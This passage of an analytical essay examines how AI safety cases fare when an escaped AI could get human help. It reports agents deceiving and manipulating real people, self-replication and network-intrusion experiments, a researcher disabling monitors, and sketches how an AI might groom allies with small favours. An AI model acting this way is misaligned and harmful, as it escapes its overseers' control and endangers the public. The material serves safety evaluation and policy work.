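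Their examples are much milder than that. One language model inadvertently caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, but they lost only an evening. The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and had two hours to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. At least two gatekeepers did, although he had nothing of value to offer them. They also knew they were talking to a man and that nothing would escape, so their decision was much easier than deciding whether to release a real AI.

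The larger difficulty is that Yudkowsky and Soares are describing an AI far more capable than any that a developer would argue is incapable. A superintelligence might need people only for physical work, but an AI that fails its proxy tasks probably lacks many other abilities, which two assistants may not be able to supply. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on automating jobs, complain that a book with such a title should contain much more evidence. The point about small numbers still applies to weaker AIs that fail at only a few steps, as in plan A, where the AI needed help with only two easy jobs to have a working business.

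An AI could also choose whom to approach, so evidence about the average person is a poor guide. It could look for the most sympathetic among the people it talks to and fit its plan to whoever agrees. It might attempt fraud with an accountant's help, or something more harmful with a laboratory technician's. A test that assigns the AI randomly chosen volunteers would miss this advantage.

But choosing well is difficult when allies are rare. Suppose that eight of an AI's 800 million users would help it, and that it can recognise all eight while wrongly picking out only one in 100,000 of the others. Its list would contain about 8,000 wrong names along with the eight right ones. If it asked everyone on the list to help with a crime, it would approach roughly a thousand wrong people for each ally, and some of them would go to the police or the press. The AI could reduce this risk by first asking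 for small, harmless favours, since someone who declines to save a file has little to report. How far people can be led from small favours to serious crimes may matter more than how many would agree to a serious crime immediately.

### Can anyone measure the danger in advance?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who doubted that Anthropic's eight pathways covered enough, also objects more broadly to relying on likely dangers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI dropped the category in the 2025 version, and Mowshowitz thinks the company will now revise its framework only after such a danger becomes known.

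He also objects that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The highest persuasion level in OpenAI's first framework described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. An AI close to that level could recruit allies who would never have volunteered. The number of allies therefore depends partly on the AI, and a count based on this year's models could be badly wrong for next year's.

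Developers can misjudge even their own models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke out during testing because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Developers have far less access to the private intentions of strangers than OpenAI had to that model, so a confident estimate of how many strangers would help an AI deserves at least as much suspicion as a confident estimate of what a model can do.

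Still, a developer can't decide which helper to assume from ignorance alone. If unknown dangers justify assuming one ally, they might also justify assuming ten, or a friendly government. And an ally isn't really an unknown unknown, since one is easy to describe in advance. Mowshowitz's argument supports a wide margin of safety better than it supports assuming any particular helper. It is also a reason not to treat the lack of known cases as evidence that allies don't exist.

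### The case for the likely helper

If the helper can be anyone, no inability claim holds for any AI. Someone who has a laboratory and already knows how to make a pathogen can make one while working with GPT-2, even though GPT-2 contributes nothing. Inability claims are meant to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, and they can't do that if they have to hold for every possible helper.

Supporters of the worst-case view can answer this by limiting the assumed helper or by subtracting what the helper could have done alone. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the safety case depend on evidence again. A developer has to decide how skilled, rich and patient the worst plausible ally would be in order to set the limits, or find out what such people can do without an AI in order to subtract it.

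Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, set out to develop weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. They did this without AI, which supports assuming the likely helper, since some of the harm that an AI and its allies could do is harm that people already do. But the example also complicates that assumption, because it shows that trained scientists will sometimes knowingly work towards mass killing when they believe in a leader.

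OpenAI's framework has a way of excluding harm that people could cause anyway. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives its closest attention to capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
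- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or as that kind of actor with older tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI wrote these criteria to choose which capabilities to track, and they don't mention helpers. The plausibility and severity criteria are fairly easy to meet for an AI with an ally. Measurability is harder because a developer can't readily count potential allies. But the developer can recruit a willing person and measure what the AI achieves with that person's help, which might be enough because the criterion requires tests of capability.

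People can do harm without AI, but that is a reason to exclude only the harm they would have done anyway, not harm that an AI recruited them to do. If an escaped AI persuades the biologist to make a pathogen she could have made without it, the outcome isn't "net new" on a narrow reading, because it was already possible. But Clymer and colleagues count an AI as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement, and that definition covers an AI that supplied only the aim. OpenAI's wording arguably covers it too, because an outcome can be new for a particular threat actor, and here the threat actor is the AI.

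OpenAI didn't track autonomous replication because it thought the threat models weren't yet mature enough. It also left long-range autonomy for further research. That capability covers an AI carrying out a long plan without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". So OpenAI considered people whom an AI tricks, but left out people who help on purpose.

### Evidence that goes out of date

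Supporters of the realistic view also say that people who fear rogue AI should have to show how it would work. Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, made this complaint in *AI Replication* (2024). He judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, arguing that an AI would need either to break into other systems in real time, which no existing model could do, or to earn money by itself and spend it on computers without help.

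The first of these obstacles has since largely disappeared. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, OpenAI reported that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Rohlf's estimate was reasonable when he made it, but it held for less than two years. A safety case based on what is likely can go out of date in the same way, possibly unnoticed.

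Rohlf also mentions that human hackers often turn to phishing or insiders because they can't see inside the systems they want to attack. An AI could do the same, so even in 2024 his estimate depended on the AI having no insider. A longer list of technical obstacles wouldn't have removed that assumption.

Those who favor the realistic assumption can answer that outdated evidence is a reason to collect new evidence. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. That works while the model is on the developer's own servers, where the developer can act on the withdrawal. It is less useful if the developer first learns that the model had a human ally when the model has already left those servers.

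### What counts as realistic?

Much of the disagreement concerns the word "realistic" in Clymer and colleagues' claim that an AI is harmless in any realistic setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) require only that a system be acceptably safe "in a given context". On that view, a safety case can legitimately specify a context in which nobody helps the AI. Engineers routinely make assumptions of this kind, such as that an airliner will have trained pilots.

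Unlike an airline, though, which can check its pilots' licences, a developer can't check the sympathies of everyone its AI might meet. Clymer and colleagues treat justifying assumptions about deployment as a separate step of a safety case. Their examples include assumptions about people, such as that companies allowed to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. The assumption that nobody will knowingly help the AI is of the same kind and needs to be justified in the same way.

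"Realistic" can also mean either typical or likely to occur at least once. A setting in which the AI has a human ally is not typical, because almost no user would help, but it may be likely to occur at least once if the AI has hundreds of millions of users. The second sense fits a safety case better, because Clymer and colleagues define a safety case by the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole period of deployment.

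### How nuclear regulators fix the helper

A similar question arises in protecting American nuclear plants. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has specified a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. According to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must defend against these attackers "with high assurance".

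The current rule, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die and helped by an insider, and who may arrive in several groups. The insider knows the plant and may help passively, by supplying information, or actively, for example by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining in the violence. The rule lists an internal threat separately. It also exempts some licence holders from preparing for truck bombs or attacks by boat, but not for inside help.

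The assumed helper has become more dangerous over time. In the 1990s, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, plants had to prepare for three attackers and one passive insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2005 Congress told it to consider help from several employees at once. The public rule doesn't specify the number of insiders. The Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that details such as specific weapons are in secret documents, which the Commission can update after its regular threat reviews without rewriting the rule.

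The Commission chose the features of an attack against which private guards "should reasonably have to defend", not the worst attack it could imagine. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The Commission disagreed, noting that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had treated them as a single act by four teams. When it proposed the rule, it also considered better airport and airline security the best protection against attack from the air.

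Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in court that the threat a plant must defend against shouldn't depend on what private guards can reasonably handle. This seems right as a point about risk, since terrorists may send more attackers than the guards can handle. But the Commission's approach makes more sense as a way of dividing responsibility, because the government can deal with attacks that are too large for a plant. Similarly, a regulator might decide that an AI developer isn't responsible for a conspiracy of fifty scientists, but the conspiracy could still do harm, so a safety case that leaves it out should identify who is supposed to handle it.

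The regulator decides what kind of insider a plant must prepare for, so the plant can't avoid preparing by arguing that its staff are loyal. AI developers mostly choose their own assumptions about helpers, and a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to assume a weak helper.

The comparison is poor in other ways. A nuclear plant's safety case is a control argument about whether guards and fences still work when an insider helps the attackers, whereas an inability argument doesn't rely on such defenses. A plant can also screen its few hundred or few thousand employees, but anyone with an internet connection could help an AI. And the Commission can draw on intelligence agencies that have long studied terrorists, while the evidence on people who help AIs consists of a few odd cases from the past few years.

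### How auditors treat collusion

The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires financial auditors to treat the risk of managers overriding a company's controls as significant at every company, and to carry out the relevant checks however honest the managers appear. But the standard also warns that collusion can make false evidence look convincing, and partly for this reason, audit reports commonly state that fraud is harder to detect than error. Auditors offer reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

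A safety case could copy this by always assuming one knowing helper and stating that it doesn't cover a large conspiracy. This limit makes some sense because the chance of exposure rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret.

An excluded scenario can do more lasting harm in AI safety than in accounting. A company can correct its accounts, and investors who own shares in many companies can absorb the loss from one fraud, but nobody can undo a pandemic. A warning in an audit report also protects the auditor from blame more than it protects the investor from fraud, and a similar warning in a safety case would do little for the public.

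### A weighted estimate

Evaluators can give each level of help a probability instead of choosing a single helper. To get the total chance that a plan succeeds, they multiply the chance of each level of help by the chance of success with that help, then add the results.

Suppose that in plan B, the twenty-step computer project, the AI has an 89% chance of getting no help, a 10% chance of getting workers for two of the steps, and a 1% chance of finding an ally who improves every step. All of these inputs are invented, including the chances of success.

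| Help | Chance of this help | Chance of success with it | Contribution to total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.08% | 0.071% | 16.1% |
| Unwitting workers | 10% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 2.4% |
| Committed ally | 1% | 35.8% | 0.358% | 81.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.44% | 100% |

The ally appears in only one case in a hundred but accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk. A developer who tested the AI alone and reported a 0.08% chance of success would have reported less than a fifth of the total. The ally case contributes more risk than the other two combined once the chance of an ally exceeds about one in 440. A developer who wants to leave allies out would therefore have to show that an ally is very unlikely, not just unlikely.

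Other plans give different answers. If either workers or an ally can open the bank account and install the computers in plan A, the same weights give the plan a total chance of success of about 4.6%, and workers account for 90% of that. A developer worried about plan A should find out whether the AI can hire people, and could spend much less time on whether it can find an ally.

The result for plan B also depends heavily on treating its steps as independent. If the AI instead understands the whole computer system either well or badly, it succeeds alone about 6% of the time. The total rises to about 6.2%, and the ally's share falls from 81.5% to about 6%. The inability argument is then weak even if nobody helps. Before arguing about allies, a developer should check that it hasn't underestimated what the AI can do alone.

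The weights are the weakest part of the calculation. A survey or a count of past cases can do little to distinguish a 1% chance of an ally from a 0.1% chance, yet that difference would change the total for plan B from 0.44% to about 0.12%. The chance also depends on how persuasive the AI is, how many people it can reach, and how long it has to look. Because nobody knows the chance of an ally, the calculation is more useful in reverse. A reviewer can work out how small the chance would have to be for the safety case to hold, and then ask whether anyone could defend a figure that low.

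### Reporting a result for each helper

A developer could also report three results: what the AI can do alone, with workers who don't know the purpose, and with a willing and informed person. It would then say which result its decision depends on and justify that choice.

Suppose an AI fails alone, fails with hired workers and succeeds with a skilled ally. Under present practice, the developer might report that the AI is incapable. Under this scheme, the developer would have to report that the AI is dangerous with a skilled ally's help and explain why it expects no such ally. It might say, for example, that the model runs only inside the company, which searches its logs for signs of recruitment. Those are reasonable grounds, but they belong to a control argument, and reviewers could ask whether the searches would catch a careful employee. If the AI fails all three tests, the developer has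 a much stronger inability claim and needn't predict anybody's behaviour, at least for helpers no more capable than the ones it tested.

The third test is the hardest to run. An employee or contractor has to play the AI's ally, and may be more skilled or less devoted than a real one. For a biological weapon, the developer can't let the AI and the ally complete the real task and has to use a proxy, but failing the proxy may not mean they would fail the real task. The developer also has to specify who the ally is, because a result for a graduate student doesn't carry over to a professor with her own laboratory. Anthropic's misuse thresholds could be a source for these descriptions.

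Publishing the results is also risky. Criminals would learn whom to recruit from a report that an AI fails alone but succeeds with a particular sort of specialist, and a future AI might read it too. Drawing on the nuclear rule, a developer could partly solve this by publishing the general type of helper and the result, and showing the details only to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

A more serious worry is that developers would report all three results and then rely on whichever was convenient. They could technically justify that choice with a paragraph asserting that allies are improbable. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the AI is dangerous, alongside each safety case, and the helper assumption would be a good thing for it to challenge. A regulator could also decide in advance which result governs which kind of harm, as the Nuclear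 Regulatory Commission does for attackers. Without either measure, reporting three results would make the assumption visible but might not change many decisions.

Developers may not be ready to support three results properly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But developers could at least state which helper they assumed in their existing tests.

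### Severity, reversibility and published weights

How much help a developer should assume depends on how bad the outcome would be if it guessed wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits on the probability of worse outcomes, and cite civil aviation, where regulators sort risks into five levels of likelihood and five of severity. In plan B, the limit determines how confident the developer has to be that there is no ally. If the developer can accept a 1% chance that the plan succeeds, the chance that the AI finds an ally can be as high as about 2.6%. At a limit of 0.1%, the figure Clymer and colleagues use as an example, the chance of an ally has to be below about 0.05%. If the limit is one in a million, the claim fails even if the AI has no help.

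For moderate harms, a developer might reasonably assume the likely helper and support that assumption with evidence about typical people. For harms that could kill thousands, the developer would need to show that the worst helper almost never appears, which current evidence can't show. Assuming the worst helper is the safer choice in those cases, mainly because the developer can test what such a helper would add but can't test whether one exists.

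Reversibility matters for similar reasons. If a bank can freeze the AI's account and the developer can switch off its server, a wrong guess about helpers leads to some lost money and embarrassment. But a helper can make the harm harder to reverse by keeping a second copy of the AI on his own computer and opening another account. Persuasion raises a related problem. OpenAI regards it as something society can correct, but Mowshowitz replies that the people who would have to correct it might be the ones the AI had persuaded. A developer that justifies a weak helper assumption on the grounds that the harm is reversible should check that it could still reverse the harm if someone were trying to prevent it from doing so.

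A model that only employees can use has the fewest potential allies, but restricting access this way protects less than it seems to. In a company of 5,000 people, the chance of an ally would pass the 0.2% level if each employee had about a one-in-two-million chance of being willing and able to help, and the AI could always find anyone who was. No background check can establish a rate that low, so the developer's case has to rest largely on limiting what any one employee can do and on detecting attempts to help the AI.

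Publishing the weights removes most of those protections. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires testers to take account of access, for example by retraining a model if its weights will be public, and under it a release of weights can call for a new assessment. The same reasoning applies to helpers. A sympathiser no longer has to steal the model, the developer can't see his conversations with it, and he can keep trying for years with better software than existed at the time of the tests. A developer that finds it was wrong about allies can change a hosted model or switch it off, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Before publishing weights, it should therefore assume that at least one capable person will take the AI's side.

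## Which autonomy thresholds matter under each assumption?

An autonomy threshold should be set at the point where an AI becomes dangerous, which depends on who might help it. In plan A, the software business, an AI working alone is harmless as long as it can't open a bank account. If it can borrow someone's account, the developer needs to know whether it can write software that people will buy.

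### The whole chain, alone

If nobody helps an AI, a single step that it always fails is enough to stop it. *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, relies on this. It splits autonomous replication into four parts: getting hold of the model's weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running while people try to regain control. A model that can't pass all the tests probably can't replicate, and the institute offers this as evidence for inability arguments. Passing them all wouldn't prove that a model can replicate, because the institute tests the parts separately.

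On 15 of the 20 tests, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. All seven failed a simulated identity check, which required a fake ID card and a matching selfie. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would have trouble using ordinary banks "without human enablers", an unusually clear statement of an assumption about human help.

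According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought replication outside the laboratory was unlikely, because the tests were simplified and the models were weak at installing copies and keeping them running.

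Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each at making a separate, working copy of themselves, and 11 succeeded at least once. Nobody intervened during the runs, but the researchers had provided the device each system copied itself to, much like an ally renting a server for an AI.

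In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a single prompt and then left it alone. The agent had to find a flaw in a website on another machine, use it to steal a password, log in, copy a model's weights across and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 have no access to their own weights, so they copied an openly available model, Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). The open models copied themselves, with Qwen3.5-122B succeeding in 9 of 47 runs (19%) and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable in a test of ability. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States,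 Finland and India in under three hours, exploiting a different flaw each time.

Air and colleagues gave the agent no help during the runs but helped it a lot beforehand. They told it which machine to attack, built one easy flaw into each website, left a password where the flaw would expose it, and chose targets with chips powerful enough to run the copy. They think that finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle to replication on the real internet, but they didn't test whether an AI could do this.

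The objection that the targets were easy is weaker than it was in May. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with cyber safeguards switched off and no human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also easier than staying in it once someone is trying to remove you.

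METR studied that last problem at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running autonomously without human knowledge or approval. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

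The companies could have withdrawn silently before publication, so the exercise wasn't a strict audit. The agents also already worked on company machines, which gave them advantages an escaped AI would lack. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's November publications address the narrower question of AI systems doing AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

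### With hired workers

If an AI can hire unwitting workers, its failure at a step is reassuring only if no worker could do that step for it. Its inability to run physical errands is therefore not very reassuring, since people readily apply for such work. Air and colleagues' results for older models show that failure at some technical steps may not be reassuring either.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. In most runs it failed to transfer the weights. Moving large files and starting a model on a server are routine work for a technician. A freelancer with a login and a short description of the job would have little reason to suspect that the server belonged to someone else. If freelancers finished the installation 80% of the time, the made-up rate used for the helpers in plan A, Opus 4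 would have succeeded in about 80% of runs, close to the 81% that Opus 4.6 reached alone.

This makes other abilities more important, starting with earning money. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An errand at RentAHuman's median price costs another $25. A model of that size would need a profit of roughly $75 a day to run one copy of itself and hire one person daily. The larger Qwen model would need up to about $220. A developer would learn more from testing whether an AI can reliably earn that much than from testing whether it can open an account, though the AI would still need a way to receive the money.

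The AI also has to divide the work and explain it. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the open models had to hand the copying to a second agent, and Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at this step. It gained full control of the target 30 times but started the second agent only 15 times, and that agent found the model's files in 12 of those runs. The second agent was a copy of the same model, working toward the same goal. A hired technician would need clearer instructions, since the AI couldn't tell him everything, but he might also ask where the files were.

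Persuasion matters too, because workers ask questions and the AI will have to give some of them a cover story. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to take "sustained action against real people" (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had asked the agents to recruit anyone, so the incident is better evidence of their willingness to deceive strangers than of their skill at it.

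The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has better evidence on skill. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, larger models shifted people's political views more, but training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. Small open models with this training could rival much bigger ones. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is very different from getting them to do a suspicious job. Still, the results suggest that an AI could become good at recruiting people well before it is good at the technical work, and a developer who tests only technical skill wouldn't notice.

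Nobody seems to have tested all of this together. The hired-tester alternative to the Mechanical Turk task would do so if it ran long enough to show whether the AI could cover its costs, and if some testers deliberately returned bad work to see whether the AI noticed.

### With a willing person

An AI that fails every test of autonomy and asks a committed ally for help ten times a day could still be dangerous if the two can do together what neither could do alone. The developer then has to find out what the AI adds to the abilities of a willing person or group, which is nearly the same question as for misuse.

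The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a misuse test of this kind. The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If one in ten people succeeded with only the internet, that would mean about one in three succeeded with AI. The institute also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they could consult a model.

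This is useful evidence about allies, because someone who took an AI's side would get the same advice, but the people in the study were in charge. A developer could run the same comparison with the AI in charge. One group would follow the AI's plan, and an equally skilled group would work without AI. The difference between their success rates would be the uplift. Comparing the first group with the AI working alone would instead measure how much a solo test understates the danger.

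The thresholds still differ because an AI could cross an ally threshold through persuasion alone, without improving anyone's technical skill. Suppose a biologist has a 10% chance of making a pathogen by herself and a 15% chance with an AI. An uplift test would measure the AI's contribution as five percentage points, which is correct if she was going to try anyway. But if she would not have tried without the AI's persuasion, her chance without it was effectively zero, and the AI added all fifteen points.

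Tests meant to measure uplift don't always involve people. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish cyberattacks in which an AI collaborates with a human from attacks that the AI carries out itself. They measure the danger of collaboration by having agents solve hacking puzzles alone, arguing that the puzzles match the skills an attacker uses. The agents tended to succeed at the first try or get stuck, and rarely recovered from an error. A human partner might well have helped them recover, so the scores may be lower than a pair could achieve. The autonomous scenario also includes a person, a malicious user whose work the AI simplifies, so the two categories are more similar than their names suggest.

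The skills an AI needs depend on which ones its human ally lacks. According to METR's progress report, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. An experienced criminal or a disloyal security engineer might supply those skills. A lonely enthusiast probably couldn't, so an AI allied with him would need more strategic skill of its own.

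One of METR's experiments shows how much human cooperation could matter inside a company. A METR researcher working at Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless judged that this would be very hard for current models. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and they can read an AI's reasoning but not a human ally's thoughts. If an employee did the planning in his head and gave the AI only harmless-looking pieces of work, the researcher's success would be a better guide to the danger than METR's judgment about models acting alone. The employee and the AI would still have to agree on an aim, and a monitor might catch that conversation.

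### The thresholds side by side

| Assumption | Decisive ability | Suitable test | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Completing every step alone and surviving attempts at removal | Replication from start to finish on defended machines; long tasks without assistance | Air and colleagues: Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another model in 81% of runs on easy targets (May 2026). AI Security Institute: two models broke into a better-defended network in every completed run (December 2026). METR: small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not (February–March 2026). |
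| Unwitting workers | Earning money, dividing and explaining work, checking results, persuading people | A budget, a working account, and hired testers who don't know the purpose | No complete test. Luna and Mona hired and directed staff with a company's backing. Agents in an AI Security Institute test acted against real people without instructions to do so (August 2026). |
| Committed ally | Adding the technical or strategic skill that the ally lacks | People following the AI's plan, compared with equally skilled people without AI | No test with the AI in charge. AI Security Institute: non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible virus instructions (December 2025). |

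The evidence is strongest on what an AI can do without human cooperation, even though the assumption that it would have none is the hardest to defend. Developers and institutes have spent years building tests for an AI acting alone, partly because these tests are cheap to repeat and don't require recruiting human subjects.

### Is replication the danger or a sign of it?

Researchers disagree about why autonomous replication deserves a threshold. Some think it is dangerous in itself. An AI that has spread to many machines has no single off switch, as Air and colleagues point out. It could also undermine an international agreement to slow AI development because, unlike companies, it wouldn't have to comply. Projects run by people need employees, whom governments can find and question.

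Sceptics reply that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the leading companies, whose newer models would soon overtake it. To keep up, it would have to improve itself with a small fraction of their resources. Running more copies would make it easier to detect, and governments could make it harder to buy or rent the chips it needs. Self-improvement without people also seems some way off. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

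Many of these sceptics still want to test for replication, because it can serve as a proxy for much more harmful abilities. Replication involves renting servers and installing software, which a decent programmer can do, whereas crippling a country's infrastructure would take an exceptional one. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it demoted replication in its framework from a trigger for safeguards to a "checkpoint", but it removed replication from the relevant thresholds in 2026.

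The argument that an escaped AI would be hard to shut down often relies on people helping the AI by buying graphics cards in shops, taking deliveries, or posing as the founders of fake startups that order chips in bulk. So anyone who thinks that replication is itself the danger has good reason to test an AI with human helpers. If governments could prevent people from fronting for an AI, chip controls would work much better and the sceptics would have a stronger case.

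The marker argument has a different weakness, since it assumes that whoever does the harder task must also do the easier one. That holds for an AI acting alone, but with a laboratory technician's help, an AI might make a pathogen without ever having to rent a server or copy itself. An AI that works inside a company can also misuse the access it already has, whether or not it could survive outside the company.

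### Does the marker still warn in time?

A marker is useful if the AI reaches it early enough for the developer to react before the AI becomes dangerous. Human help makes the AI dangerous sooner but doesn't change when it reaches the marker, because the AI is still tested working alone. The developer therefore has less time to react, and the warning may come too late.

Claude Opus 4.6 was released nine months after Claude Opus 4. If a technician who finished the installation four times in five would have raised Opus 4's score to that of Opus 4.6, then help was worth about nine months of progress on this task. A developer could go that long without knowing that its model, helped by one freelancer, could already do what the threshold was meant to catch. The estimate is rough because it depends on easy targets and an invented success rate. Help would be worth less on a task where the AI's mistakes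 were spread across every step.

Biology may be a real case of a late warning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* judged AI self-replication in the real world unlikely, but it also found that AI was already giving non-experts substantial help with virus protocols. A developer that used self-replication as its only marker would not have been alerted to this. However, the marker's defenders mostly had in mind harm that an AI causes directly, and writing feasible instructions is only part of making a weapon.

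Openly available models leave even less time, since a sympathiser can run one where no developer is watching. According to the AI Security Institute, recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If human help is equivalent to nine months of model progress, an open model with a helper could reach a given level two to five months before the best closed model reaches it alone. This estimate combines figures from different tests, and the open models lagged further behind in Air and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs and Opus 4 did so in every run.

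Lowering the score at which the marker triggers safeguards wouldn't distinguish an AI that needs one simple favour from an AI that is bad at everything. Developers would do better to record each step and score the AI as if a helper had done the steps a helper could do. GPT-5 and the small Qwen3.5-35B both scored zero in Air and colleagues' test, but GPT-5 had logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs and the Qwen model in 9 of 25. With a technician who completes 80% of installations, GPT-5's score would rise to about 77% and Qwen's to about 29%. This adjustment requires no new experiment, but it leaves out the work of finding and instructing the technician.

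## Does any inability argument survive once helpers are allowed?

Adjusting one test score for a technician's help shows only whether the model would still fail that test. In a safety case, a developer makes the broader claim that the AI couldn't cause the harm at all. Human help has very different effects on the arguments they might use. They might argue that the AI can't do one essential step, that it makes too many mistakes over the whole plan, or that it adds nothing to what its helpers could do alone. Or they might argue that the plan needs more help than a stated budget allows, or a speed or scale that people can't supply.

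### One essential step is missing

This argument has three premises: every route to the harm includes a certain step, the AI can't do that step, and nobody will do it for the AI. Developers usually state only the first two. They can support the first by having a red team look for routes that avoid the step, and the second by testing the AI after serious attempts to draw the ability out. The third needs evidence about people, and it is false if even one person does the step, paid or unpaid.

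All seven models in RepliBench failed a simulated identity check. A user who lends the AI his own account removes that obstacle without making the AI any more capable.

If the helpers are unwitting workers, an inability argument holds only if the step the AI can't do is one that nobody sells as a service or one that would alarm anyone asked to do it, such as handing over a dangerous pathogen. Someone knowingly helping the AI wouldn't be alarmed, so the developer then has to argue that few people can do the step and that none of them would do it for an AI, which is a claim about those people's loyalty. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns in a footnote that as systems become more autonomous, it gets harder to base an inability argument on tools or access the AI lacks, because the AI might acquire them itself. Willing helpers would make it easier for the AI to acquire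 them.

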